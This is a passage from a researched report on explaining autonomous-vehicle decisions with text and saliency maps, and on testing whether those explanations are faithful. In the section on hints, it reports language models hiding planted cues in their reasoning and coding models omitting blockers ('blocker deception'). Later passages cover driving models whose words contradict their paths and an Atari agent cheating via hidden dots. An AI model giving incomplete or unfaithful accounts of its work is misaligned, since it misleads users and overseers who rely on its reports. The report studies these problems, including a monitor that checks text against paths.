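The last column is extrapolation. Mayer's participants studied academic material and took tests on applying it to new problems, whereas a passenger gets one short sentence and mainly wants to know whether to worry. Mayer also stresses that each principle has limits and calls for more studies in natural settings. The advice to leave out the caption is the least safe to copy, because deaf passengers and anyone in a noisy car need captions.

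A passenger can at least look at a screen without risk. A person who supervises a partly automated car may have to take over, so an explanation competes with watching the road. Wickens's multiple resource model, the subject of *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, predicts when two tasks will interfere. It classifies tasks along four dimensions:

- the stage of processing, which is either perceiving and thinking or choosing and carrying out a response;
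- the sense involved, sight or hearing;
- the type of vision, either focal (sharp central vision, used to read and to recognise objects) or ambient (vision across the whole field, used for orientation and movement);
- the type of content, spatial or verbal.

The more of these that two tasks share, the more they interfere with each other. Reading a message requires focal vision, which the driver also needs to recognise a hazard. Keeping the car in its lane relies more on ambient vision. If the model is right, a driver who is reading an explanation may steer well but still fail to notice a child at the kerb.

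Speech should interfere less, since driving is mostly visual and spatial. But *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance* points out that, under this model, spoken spatial material conflicts with driving more than purely verbal material. This is a reason to give the cause in speech and show the location with an outline. Speech still takes attention from driving, because the theory also includes a general pool of attention that all tasks share, as *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference* explains.

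A simple calculation shows how much reading can cost. At 240 words a minute, a plausible speed for easy text, a 20-word message takes

20 ÷ 240 × 60 = 5 seconds.

If a driver spends about five seconds reading an explanation at 50 km/h, the car travels about 70 metres. Zadeh and colleagues found that human explanations of driving average 13.8 words, which take about 3.5 seconds to read, and in that time the car travels about 48 metres. A driver would probably look up at the road while reading, which makes each glance away shorter but the total reading time longer.

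A picture on the dashboard also takes the driver's eyes off the road. An outline projected onto the windscreen, over the woman, would keep them on the road, but it might cover something else that matters. So a picture should help most when there are several candidates and the viewer's eyes are free, or when the highlight is on the object the viewer should be watching anyway. It should hinder when it is far from that object or marks so many things that the important one is hard to find.

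### Measuring what the policy responded to

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what to highlight. One way to find out is to change part of the image and see whether the policy's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for agents that play video games, by blurring one small area at a time. The blurred image is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

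I is the original image, and A is a copy blurred all over. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, highest at the point (i, j) and fading to nearly 0 a few pixels away. The sign ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred around (i, j) and almost unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of that point is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π stands for the raw scores that the network gives each action before converting them to probabilities, and I′ is the input with the current frame blurred. In words, the program subtracts the new scores from the old ones, squares the differences, adds them up and halves the total. Repeating this across the image produces a heat map. To save time, the researchers tested only every fifth pixel in each direction, which for their images of 80 × 80 pixels means 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400.

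They chose blur because covering an area with a grey square adds edges and colours that were not there, and a network might respond to the square itself. Blurring the ball in Pong just makes its position less certain. But blur removes fine detail and leaves broad patches of light much as they were. If the robotaxi stopped because of a wide area of glare from the van's door, blurring a small part of the glare might barely change the image, and the map could understate the glare's effect.

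In Pong, the map for a winning agent showed it responding mainly to its own paddle and hardly at all to the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent, but separate tests are needed to establish whether a map can support that kind of explanation.

Another weakness is that the formula measures any change in the scores, including changes unrelated to the action taken. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White wins by moving a bishop to trap two black pieces. White's queen has no part in the plan, but the older methods highlight it because removing the queen makes every white move worse. They also highlight a black pawn, because removing it would make a different bishop move attractive.

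Their method, SARFA, corrects for both. It uses Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. For the chosen action â, it computes

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a),

summing over all the actions, and then the fall in this quantity when part of the state changes from s to s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

This is specificity. A change that makes every action worse by the same amount leaves Δp at zero. For relevance, the method measures how much the relative values of the *other* actions have shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It sets K = 1/(1 + D) and combines the two:

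S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

This average is low if either K or Δp is low. In the robotaxi example, the invented scores are 4 for stopping, 1 for slowing down and 0 for driving on. They serve as both the network's raw scores and its Q-values so that the two formulas are comparable.

| Area blurred | New scores (stop, slow, drive on) | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 1, 1, 0 | 4.5 | 0.68 |
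| The parked van | 4, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| The wet road | 1, −2, −3 | 13.5 | 0 |

The older formula gives the woman and the van the same saliency, although blurring the van only raised the score for driving on and left the score for stopping unchanged. It gives the wet road three times as much because blurring it lowered all three scores, even though the car's preference for stopping over the alternatives did not change. SARFA ranks the woman first and gives the road no saliency.

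For a passenger who asks "why did you stop?", SARFA's map is clearly the better answer. An engineer who wants to know everything that affects the network might still prefer the older map. Puri and colleagues also tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces, and it matched their choices better than the older methods did. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, because the players marked what matters to a human solving the puzzle, not what the chess program computed.

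Two other types of map need less computation. A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Engineers can calculate it from the network's own mathematics without hundreds of extra runs, but Greydanus and colleagues found the results hard to read, partly because tiny changes to individual pixels may not match anything that could happen in a real scene. An attention map shows the attention weights that some networks already compute for each part of the image, so it needs almost no extra computation. But a high weight shows only that a region *could* have affected the output, and an engineer would have to alter the region to find out whether it did.

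### Tying the sentence to the highlight

A saliency map and a written explanation can each be reasonable and still be about different things. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to prevent this by connecting the part of the system that drives to the part that explains. They also created BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 annotated driving videos, totaling about 77 hours and more than 26,000 actions. Annotators familiar with American traffic rules imagined themselves as driving instructors and described what the driver was doing and, in a separate box, why.

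The driving network, or controller, divides each camera image into 240 regions and gives each an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It uses the weighted image to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. A second network then generates the sentence, and the researchers compared three ways of relating it to the controller:

- Under strong alignment, the explainer works directly from the regions as the controller weighted them.
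- Under weak alignment, the explainer has its own attention map, and training penalises it for differing from the controller's.
- Without alignment, the explainer has its own map and no penalty, so its sentences are rationales.

All three also receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. The penalty under weak alignment is

L = λ Σ D(αᶜ ‖ αʲ),

where αᶜ is the controller's map, αʲ is the explainer's, D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum runs over time, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the controller puts 0.7 of its weight on the woman, 0.2 on the van and 0.1 elsewhere. An explainer with the same weights has a divergence of zero. One with 0.1 on the woman, 0.8 on the van and 0.1 elsewhere has a divergence of about 1.1, so training pushes it back towards the woman.

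In one example, the controller gave weight to a vehicle ahead. The aligned explainers generated "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the explainer without alignment missed the vehicle and generated "because it's turning to the right". The average gain was small. When three judges rated explanations for 250 video clips, a majority accepted 66.0% with weak alignment, 64.0% without alignment and 62.4% with strong alignment. These gaps of five and four clips could easily be chance. In all three versions, judges accepted more than 90% of the sentences about *what* the car was doing, so most of the errors were in the reasons.

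The ratings also can't show whether alignment achieved its purpose, because judges could assess whether a reason was correct for the video but not whether it was the controller's reason. The design is a better argument for alignment, since it makes it harder for the sentence to depend on parts of the image that the controller ignored. The explainer could still use the right region and name the wrong thing in it.

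The researchers made the maps easier to read by penalising the controller for spreading its attention widely, but this also made the controller less accurate. At the setting they used in the human ratings, the average error in predicted acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared, and at the strongest setting it reached 5.02.

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) joins text and picture differently, in a model that answers questions about photographs. The model chooses an answer, then uses the question, the answer and the image to create a new attention map. It generates a sentence from the regions that the map emphasises. The researchers trained it on explanations written by people, without showing it which regions to emphasise. It learned to select relevant regions because doing so improved the sentences it generated.

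Their examples show that text and pictures fail in different cases. When the question was whether a surfer was leaning forward, the model's written explanation was that he was riding a wave, which was true but unhelpful, while the highlighting on his body made the lean obvious. When the question was whether a scene was cloudy, the model highlighted patches of sky, which could have supported either answer, but its sentence about a clear blue sky answered the question.

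Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the model had answered correctly, without showing them its answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Explanation shown | Questions about photographs | Naming an activity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text from a model that cannot point | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and highlighting from the full model | 70.0% | 80.5% |

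The full model (last row) did best, but the highlight may not be the only reason. The full model also wrote better sentences than the model that could not point.

Their results also give reason to doubt that the explanations are faithful to how the model decides. Volunteers had marked the regions that justified each answer, and the researchers measured how well the model's maps correlated with these marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For naming activities, the map made for the explanation scored 0.39, and the map the model had used to choose its answer scored 0.01. So the model pointed to evidence that people found sensible, but its attention had been quite different when it chose the answer. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, states that a model need not use the same evidence to decide and to justify.

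Since then, grounding has become more precise. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, describes successors to BDD-X that focus on the objects influencing a decision or pair explanations with outlines of those objects. Many recent vision-language models can also output a box with a phrase, typically by writing the coordinates of the box's corners next to the words. For "a woman at the kerb", the model adds four numbers, which the display uses to draw a rectangle around her.

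Researchers usually score such a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A perfect box scores 1. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by half its width scores only ⅓, because the two boxes share half a box's area and together cover one and a half. On an otherwise empty pavement, the passenger would still know which person the shifted box marked, but in a crowd half of it might cover someone else.

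A high score shows only that the box fits the phrase, not that the object affected the policy. Such a box can look very similar to a marking based on a saliency map, and a passenger cannot tell which one the designer has used. An engineer could combine both methods by taking the box from the language model, blurring what is inside it and running the policy again. If the car still stops, the engineer should re-examine the explanation.

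### Words that repair pictures

Wang, Yuan and colleagues argue instead, in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, that pictures are ambiguous and that language makes them precise. A heat map shows which pixels mattered, but viewers have to decide what those pixels mean, and they may disagree.

The researchers worked with Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A group agreed on fixed rules for turning a saliency map over the game's objects into an explanation, so the training sentences would not depend on any one person's guess. The researchers then trained a network on 19,419 game images with these sentences. The network gives weight to different parts of the image for each word it generates, and the researchers could display those parts word by word.

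In one case, the highlight was repeatedly on a ghost while Pacman moved towards it. From the picture alone, a viewer might think the agent was chasing the ghost or had failed to notice the danger. According to the sentence, Pacman was heading for a nearby dot. Highlighting could be just as ambiguous in the robotaxi, where an outline around the woman might mean that the car is waiting for her, has only detected her, or has come to pick her up.

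This argument is sound, but the system is a weak example of it. Words clarify an ambiguous picture only if they are correct, and on new images the best version got the direction of Pacman's move right only 64% of the time. A fluent sentence with the wrong direction is worse than a vague heat map. A template could have stated the direction without error, because the exact direction is available from the game program.

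The two arguments are compatible because words and pictures leave out different information. The sentence "Yielding to a pedestrian" doesn't identify the pedestrian, and an outline around a woman doesn't explain why she is marked, so the passenger needs both. The passenger can also check one against the other. If the car's screen displays "pedestrian" but outlines a litter bin, the passenger can tell that something is wrong, which the sentence alone would not reveal.

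### When the model misreads the scene

A vision-language model that misjudges where something is will highlight the wrong object. The best models now make few such errors, but most of their remaining errors on simple questions involve vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But the questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a group counted only if a model answered all four correctly four times each, the same five models averaged 86%.

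Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest category was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%), followed by miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring difficulty, which is worrying for street scenes, where vans and other people can block the view of a pedestrian. A language model sorted the errors into these categories, so the percentages are approximate, though a second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases.

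These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't mean that a model misplaces 31% of objects. The researchers also chose questions that some earlier model had failed, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a model would misread an ordinary street. For illustration, suppose a model outlined the right object 98% of the time and explained 20 stops on a long ride. If errors were independent, the chance of no wrong outlines would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one ride in three would have at least one wrong outline.

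Three details of the exam matter for cars:

- More reasoning time did little for vision. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. A car could not wait for long reasoning anyway.
- Smaller models did much worse. On the vision questions, consistency ranged from 90% for the best model to 4% for one of the small, fast ones, and a model that has to run quickly inside a vehicle may well be small.
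- When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four variants. A developer who sees a correct outline in one test image therefore can't assume that the model will get a nearly identical scene right.

Individual testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' overall scores. But counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. So a passenger is likely to notice when a model miscounts the people at a crossing, and to find the error absurd.

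Models do worse still when they have to search an image methodically. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models solved 10.6% of tasks such as counting separate regions, while three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may be smaller now.

A designer can avoid some of these errors by not asking the language model for coordinates. A self-driving car usually tracks nearby objects already, often with radar or laser sensors as well as cameras. The program can number those objects and ask the model to explain the stop by referring to a number, such as "waiting for pedestrian 2". The display then draws the outline from the tracking data. The outline will be about as accurate as the tracking, but the model can still choose the wrong number. If the car braked for glare, there may be no numbered object to choose.

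## Tests of whether an explanation matches the real decision

To find out whether a car's explanation matches its real decision, a tester has to change something and see what else changes, or compare the words with what the car does next. Reading the explanation more carefully does not help. When the car brakes for glare, an outline drawn from its tracking data can still sit exactly on a woman, and neither the outline nor the sentence beside it will look wrong.

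### Three ways to test the robotaxi

One test changes the stated cause and checks whether the decision changes too. If the explanation is "Stopping for the woman at the kerb", an engineer can erase her from the recorded camera images and run the policy again. If the policy no longer stops the car, she affected the decision. If it still does, the explanation is in doubt but not disproved, because the policy might stop for more than one thing. The table shows what four invented policies would do.

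| Removed from the images | Stops for the woman | Stops for the glare | Stops for either | Stops only for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| The woman | drives on | stops | stops | drives on |
| The glare | stops | drives on | stops | drives on |
| Both | drives on | drives on | drives on | drives on |

If the engineer removes only the woman, the car still stops whether its policy is to stop for the glare alone or for either one. The engineer therefore has to remove only the glare in a separate run. If the car stops both times, removing both at once shows whether it was stopping for either of them or for something else. Each additional possible cause doubles the number of combinations, so ten would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs.

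Some models write their reasoning first and use it as an input to the plan. For these models, the engineer can keep the images the same and edit the text instead, for example to "The road is clear." If the plan doesn't change, the original text probably had little effect on it.

Another test changes a possible cause that the explanation leaves out. For example, the engineer adds glare to a recording in which the car originally drove on. If the car now stops but the explanation is about a pedestrian, the explanation is unfaithful. This test can expose only those omitted causes that somebody thought to try.

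Another test compares the stated intention with the action. If the screen shows "Waiting until she has crossed" while the planned path has the car moving off within a second, a program could detect the conflict on the road without rerunning anything. However, a match is only weak evidence of the cause. A car that stopped because of glare is also standing still, so the same message would pass the test.

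### Hints that language models leave out

Much of the early evidence comes from language models answering exam questions, because researchers can easily plant a cause in a question. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put misleading cues into prompts. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the right answer to every worked example was (A). The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

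*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models that, unlike the earlier ones, were trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint was then almost certainly a cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The rest of the reasoning may still have been true, but a reader could not rely on it to include everything that mattered.

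A program that operates a computer may leave an obstacle it met out of its explanation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports two tests in which these models failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could evidently have reported many of these obstacles. A user who reads a report with such an omission may assume that the program used a file it never found.

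### Driving models whose words and paths come apart

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained driving models to write their reasoning and then plan a path. The models received camera images and a text description of the car's speed, recent motion and route. The researchers kept the images the same but mirrored the recent motion in the text, so a car that had been drifting left was described as drifting right. The planned path switched sides, but in every case they inspected by hand, the written reasoning still supported the original direction. The explanations therefore did not reveal that the recent motion was determining the plan.

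The same researchers found that a model trained without images or written reasoning scored 92.9 out of 100 for planning three seconds ahead, compared with 92.6 for a model trained with both. When they replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was 92.4. An average score can hide changes in individual paths, so these scores are weaker evidence than the mirrored motion.

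Later tests suggest that the result depends on the model. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced models' written reasoning in a driving simulator, after confirming that reinserting a model's own text changed nothing. In ORION, a research model, inserting a text that had accompanied braking shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order did so in 81.4%, and the repeated word "depicts" did so in 90.4%, with about twice the effect. The text influenced ORION, but apparently not through its meaning.

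Yet at low speed, ORION's actions matched its stated intentions in 96.5% of cases when the intention was to accelerate and in 85.7% when it was to slow down. The words and the action probably both depended on the same images, which is enough to make them agree.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 showed nearly the reverse pattern. Its words and actions agreed less often, but the meaning of the words affected its driving. On an empty road, inserted text about a car ahead left the simulated vehicle 20.1 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. When the researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text stating that the road was clear, the vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With its own reasoning, it always stopped. The inserted text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Alpamayo had learned from real footage, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar and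 may have made it depend more on text than it would on a road. Still, the trials show a risk of this kind of faithfulness, because a car that acts on its stated reasoning can hit someone when that reasoning is false.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving. They measured how far an edit to the reasoning moved the planned path, and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

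Δ = D(edited, original) − D(reworded, original).

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. Suppose changing "stop for the woman" to "drive on" moves the robotaxi's path by 0.9 metres, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning moves it by 0.2 metres. The change in meaning then accounts for 0.7 metres. To compare models, the researchers expressed these effects as a percentage of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

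| Model | Effect of writing in a different decision | Effect of deleting the text | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | about 0% | 7% | too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | about 0% | 71 of 155 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA, another research model, more than changing the text's meaning did. For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text moved the path no more than rewording it did, but inserting text that stated a wrong decision moved the path considerably. One interpretation is that false text can mislead this model, but its own text normally adds little to the plan. Inserting false text shows how much text can affect the path, which may be more than the model's own text did in the original drive.

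The researchers also erased objects that the models had named as reasons. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object, but the path did not always follow that reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to "nudge right" around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the model's stated intention changed to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

In the last column of the table, the Alpamayo models' paths ended on the stated side only about half the time. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of recordings. But the researchers judged the side by where the path ended, and *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how this can mislead. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan is to nudge left, and its path ends 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading because the road bends right. The car did move left relative to its lane. Some of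 the apparent contradictions may therefore be small movements on curved roads.

One result conflicts with the finding that text steers Alpamayo 1.5. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning in a single scene with several incompatible versions, and the path did not change. One scene can't outweigh the many in the other two studies, and the text may matter only when the images leave the decision open.

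Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between errors in a model's planned paths and how well it answered questions about causes. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Neither score measures whether a model's explanation gives the reason for its own action. More usefully, they found that the driving models tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes, while general-purpose models tended to make the opposite mistake. The driving models' mistake could lead the robotaxi to cite the man unloading the van when he was irrelevant to its decision.

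### When a mismatch is a warning

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes how a model's explanation can contradict its path if training does not penalise the disagreement. For example, a model can output text saying that it is yielding to a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, while its path does not yield. The text then fails as an explanation, but a program that detects the contradiction in time might prevent an accident.

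Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 pairs of written reasoning and planned path from Alpamayo 1.5, judging each pair by hand. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One described a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%).

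They then used language models to make the comparison automatically. The best version also received the path's position relative to the lane. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, whereas safety monitors that did not use the text flagged at most four. But it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, so 18 of its 25 alarms were false. The two unsafe paths it missed matched the text.

The monitor would probably do worse on the road, where nobody would first remove the unreliable texts. The 50 pairs the researchers set aside contained eight more unsafe paths. If the car wrongly classifies the road as clear and drives accordingly, its words and path will still agree.

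### Claims drawn from saliency maps

Highlighting needs the same kind of testing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. In 40 of these, the researchers had inferred what an agent was doing or had learned, rather than describing where the map was bright. Only three of the 46 claims were backed by further experiments.

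Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims in video games. They changed the state of the game itself, so the agent still received a normal game image. Blurring or masking, by contrast, can produce images unlike any the agent saw in training.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, moving the wall sideways should have moved the bright area with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. This counts against the general claim, though an agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the screen.

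The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies:

- The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score followed much the same pattern each time. The map could not show how the agent used the score.
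- Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Measurements showed no meaningful relation between distance and saliency, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. People had seen a pattern that was not there.

These tests covered one type of agent in two simple games, so they do not show how often saliency maps mislead people about cars. But they show that an engineer who sees a bright patch over the woman should move her to the opposite kerb in the recording and make a new map. If the patch stays on the right, the policy may have responded to that part of the street or to the light there. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find ideas for such experiments, not as explanations in themselves.

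### A picture beside an unfaithful sentence

Adding a picture cannot make an unfaithful sentence faithful, because it does not change how the car made its decision. The picture may still reveal the problem, depending on where it comes from. If the display draws a box around whatever fits the phrase "the woman at the kerb", the box looks like a second piece of evidence to the passenger, but it is not, because it is based on the sentence.

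A saliency map computed from the policy is a more independent test. As an invented example, suppose the explanation names a pedestrian in all 1,000 stops, but glare caused 50 of them. The map marks the pedestrian in 90% of the stops caused by a pedestrian and in 20% of the glare stops. The map and the explanation then agree in 855 + 10 = 865 stops, and the explanation is false in 10 of these, or about 1%. They disagree in 95 + 40 = 135 stops, and the explanation is false in 40 of these, or about 30%. When they disagree, an engineer therefore has good reason to rerun the stop without the pedestrian, even though the explanation is right in most of these cases.

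If the box were drawn from the phrase, it would match the sentence in all 1,000 stops, and 5% of the explanations would still be false. A box around a litter bin would still show that the scene was misread or the box misplaced, but not what caused the stop.

This kind of checking is more a job for engineers and software than for passengers. A passenger may not be able to tell whether a bright patch over wet road means a fault in the policy, a fault in the map or a sensible response to a slippery surface.

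### The dispute over rationales

Critics such as Milani and colleagues argue that plausible rationales lead to unfounded trust, and that users may take an explanation as causal when it describes only a correlation. Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales by comparing them to the reasons people give for their own actions afterward. Zhang and colleagues ask only that an explanation be faithful enough to be useful.

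The tests on driving models support one of the defenders' points, that words can predict an action without causing it. ORION's stated intentions usually agreed with what it did, even though a meaningless string of words could slow it down more than a sensible text. Such a system could be useful to a passenger who wants to know whether the car is about to speed up. For this purpose, the developer needs to show that stated intentions match actions in the conditions where people will ride. Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION in the simulator that had produced its training data, so this agreement might not carry over to a real street.

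Similarly, the woman at the kerb needs the car to wait after it displays "Waiting for you to cross", whatever made it stop. But high average accuracy is not enough for her, because she may step out the one time the message is wrong.

The critics are right about anyone who has to find or judge a fault, such as the remote operator, an engineer or a court. A rationale that predicts the system's behaviour well on ordinary days could still lead them to the wrong cause. They need tests that change the stated cause, and causes the explanation left out, to see whether the decision changes. The comparison with people does not justify relying on the rationale here either, since investigators check a driver's account against the brake marks and the video when they can.

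A designer who cannot show that the stated reason is the real one could have the system report only facts that can be checked against its sensor data. For example, a car could say, "The car has stopped. There is a pedestrian at the kerb on the right," without claiming that it stopped because of the pedestrian. Many passengers would still infer that it did, but the operator's version of the message could add that the cause is unconfirmed.

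## Laboratory experiments comparing text, pictures and both

An explanation can pass every technical test and still not help its readers understand the system, so researchers give people different explanations of the same decisions and measure what they learn. Most of these experiments use a game or a simulated robot on a screen, where misunderstandings do no harm. Researchers can use them to compare formats well, but not to learn how a worried passenger would react.

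### Understanding and approval

In a test of understanding, participants do a task that has a right answer, such as predicting an agent's next action, picking the better of two agents, finding the cause of a failure, or answering questions about a mission that the experimenter has paused. Ratings record whether participants find an explanation clear, satisfying or trustworthy. They are quick to collect and matter in their own right, because a passenger who finds explanations annoying may switch them off.

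Readers can like an explanation that doesn't help them, because they can judge whether it is plausible but usually not whether it is faithful or complete. The students in the rescue-game study, for example, liked a text that made their predictions worse.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, measured understanding and confidence by asking 238 lay people online to diagnose failures of a simulated inspection robot. Participants watched a video, chose from a list what had gone wrong and stated their confidence. They then read the robot's written explanation and answered again. Each of five groups read a different style of text. The examples below paraphrase the texts for a robot that had run low on power.

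| Content of the text | Example | Correct diagnoses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | I was going from A to B. | little change | little change |
| Action | I could not follow my planned path. | no significant effect | little change |
| Action and history | I set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue. | no significant effect | rose |
| Action and cause | I could not continue because I was low on power. | rose | rose |
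| Action, history and cause | I set off, then slowed to a stop because I was low on power. | rose | rose |

The history that gave no cause made people more confident but no better at diagnosis. It added detail about something they had already watched, and they seem to have mistaken that detail for insight. The texts in the last two rows practically state the answer, so their gains are less impressive than they look. Trust was highest with the fullest text.

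Ratings can also follow trust much more closely than performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 online participants answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent, then rate its explanations on a 30-item questionnaire. People who gave higher ratings also tended to trust the agent more (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their ratings were only weakly related to how many questions they answered correctly (0.15). Squaring these figures suggests that ratings share roughly 31% of their variation with trust and 2% with correct answers.

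Even a test with right answers can fail to reveal over-reliance. In a made-up example, a remote operator reviews 100 robotaxi decisions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Operator correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 87 of 100 |
| Fluent explanation | 89 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 91 of 100 |

With the explanation, the operator's overall score rises by four points because the operator makes fewer needless interventions, but the operator misses eight faults instead of three. Experiments therefore need to include wrong decisions and count them separately, which many do not.

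### A visual display against template text

In the most direct comparison of words and pictures for explaining an agent, pictures did better, but the text was unusually hard to read. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues built PolicyExplainer, a visual display for questioning an agent. It shows the conditions behind an action as coloured bands running through the relevant features, such as the positions of a taxi and its passenger. The researchers compared it with Hayes and Shah's template method, which lists all the conditions that apply in one long sentence.

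Ten computer science graduate students used both versions, in varying order, to study a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. None had much experience with agents that learn by trial and error. They told the experimenter when they thought they understood an explanation, and the researchers recorded the average time this took.

| Question | Visual display | Template text |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
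| Why not? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The text times leave out trials in which students gave up, which happened with all three types of question, so text looks faster than it was. Each student had three trials per question type, making 30 trials for each type. If students had given up on six of the 30 "when" trials after three minutes, including those trials would raise the average for text from 55.8 to about 81 seconds. The near tie in the last row may therefore result from leaving out the abandoned trials.

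When students finished, they interpreted every explanation correctly in both formats, so the display's measured advantages were speed and students' willingness to continue. Students also rated the display easier to understand, more trustworthy and less tiring.

This comparison does not show that pictures explain agents better than words do. One participant, complaining about the length of the text, said "I felt like giving up". Students using the display could also consult other panels that showed the taxi's situation and the rewards it expected. The researchers did not test a short sentence giving the two or three conditions that mattered, which might have done as well as the coloured bands.

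These students also differed from typical non-experts. They had hands-on training before working on a large, high-resolution screen with eight linked sections, and two of the ten still suggested adding a tutorial. An engineer or a trained operator might accept such a complex display and the training it requires, but a passenger who has just felt the car brake would not.

Later in the session, the students explored a warehouse robot that had room for two boxes but had learned to carry only one. All ten found this case the most interesting, and the explanations helped them make sense of it. As in the chat trial in the rescue game, explanations seemed most valuable when the agent did something odd. The students did not use the text version here, so the result does not show which format works better.

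### What saliency maps add

A heat map should be most useful for showing where an agent gets its information. Greydanus and colleagues tested such a case in a survey of 31 students. They trained two agents to play Breakout almost identically. One had learned to cheat by reading coloured dots at the top of the screen that encoded an expert player's next move. The other agent's dots were random, so it had to respond to the game itself.

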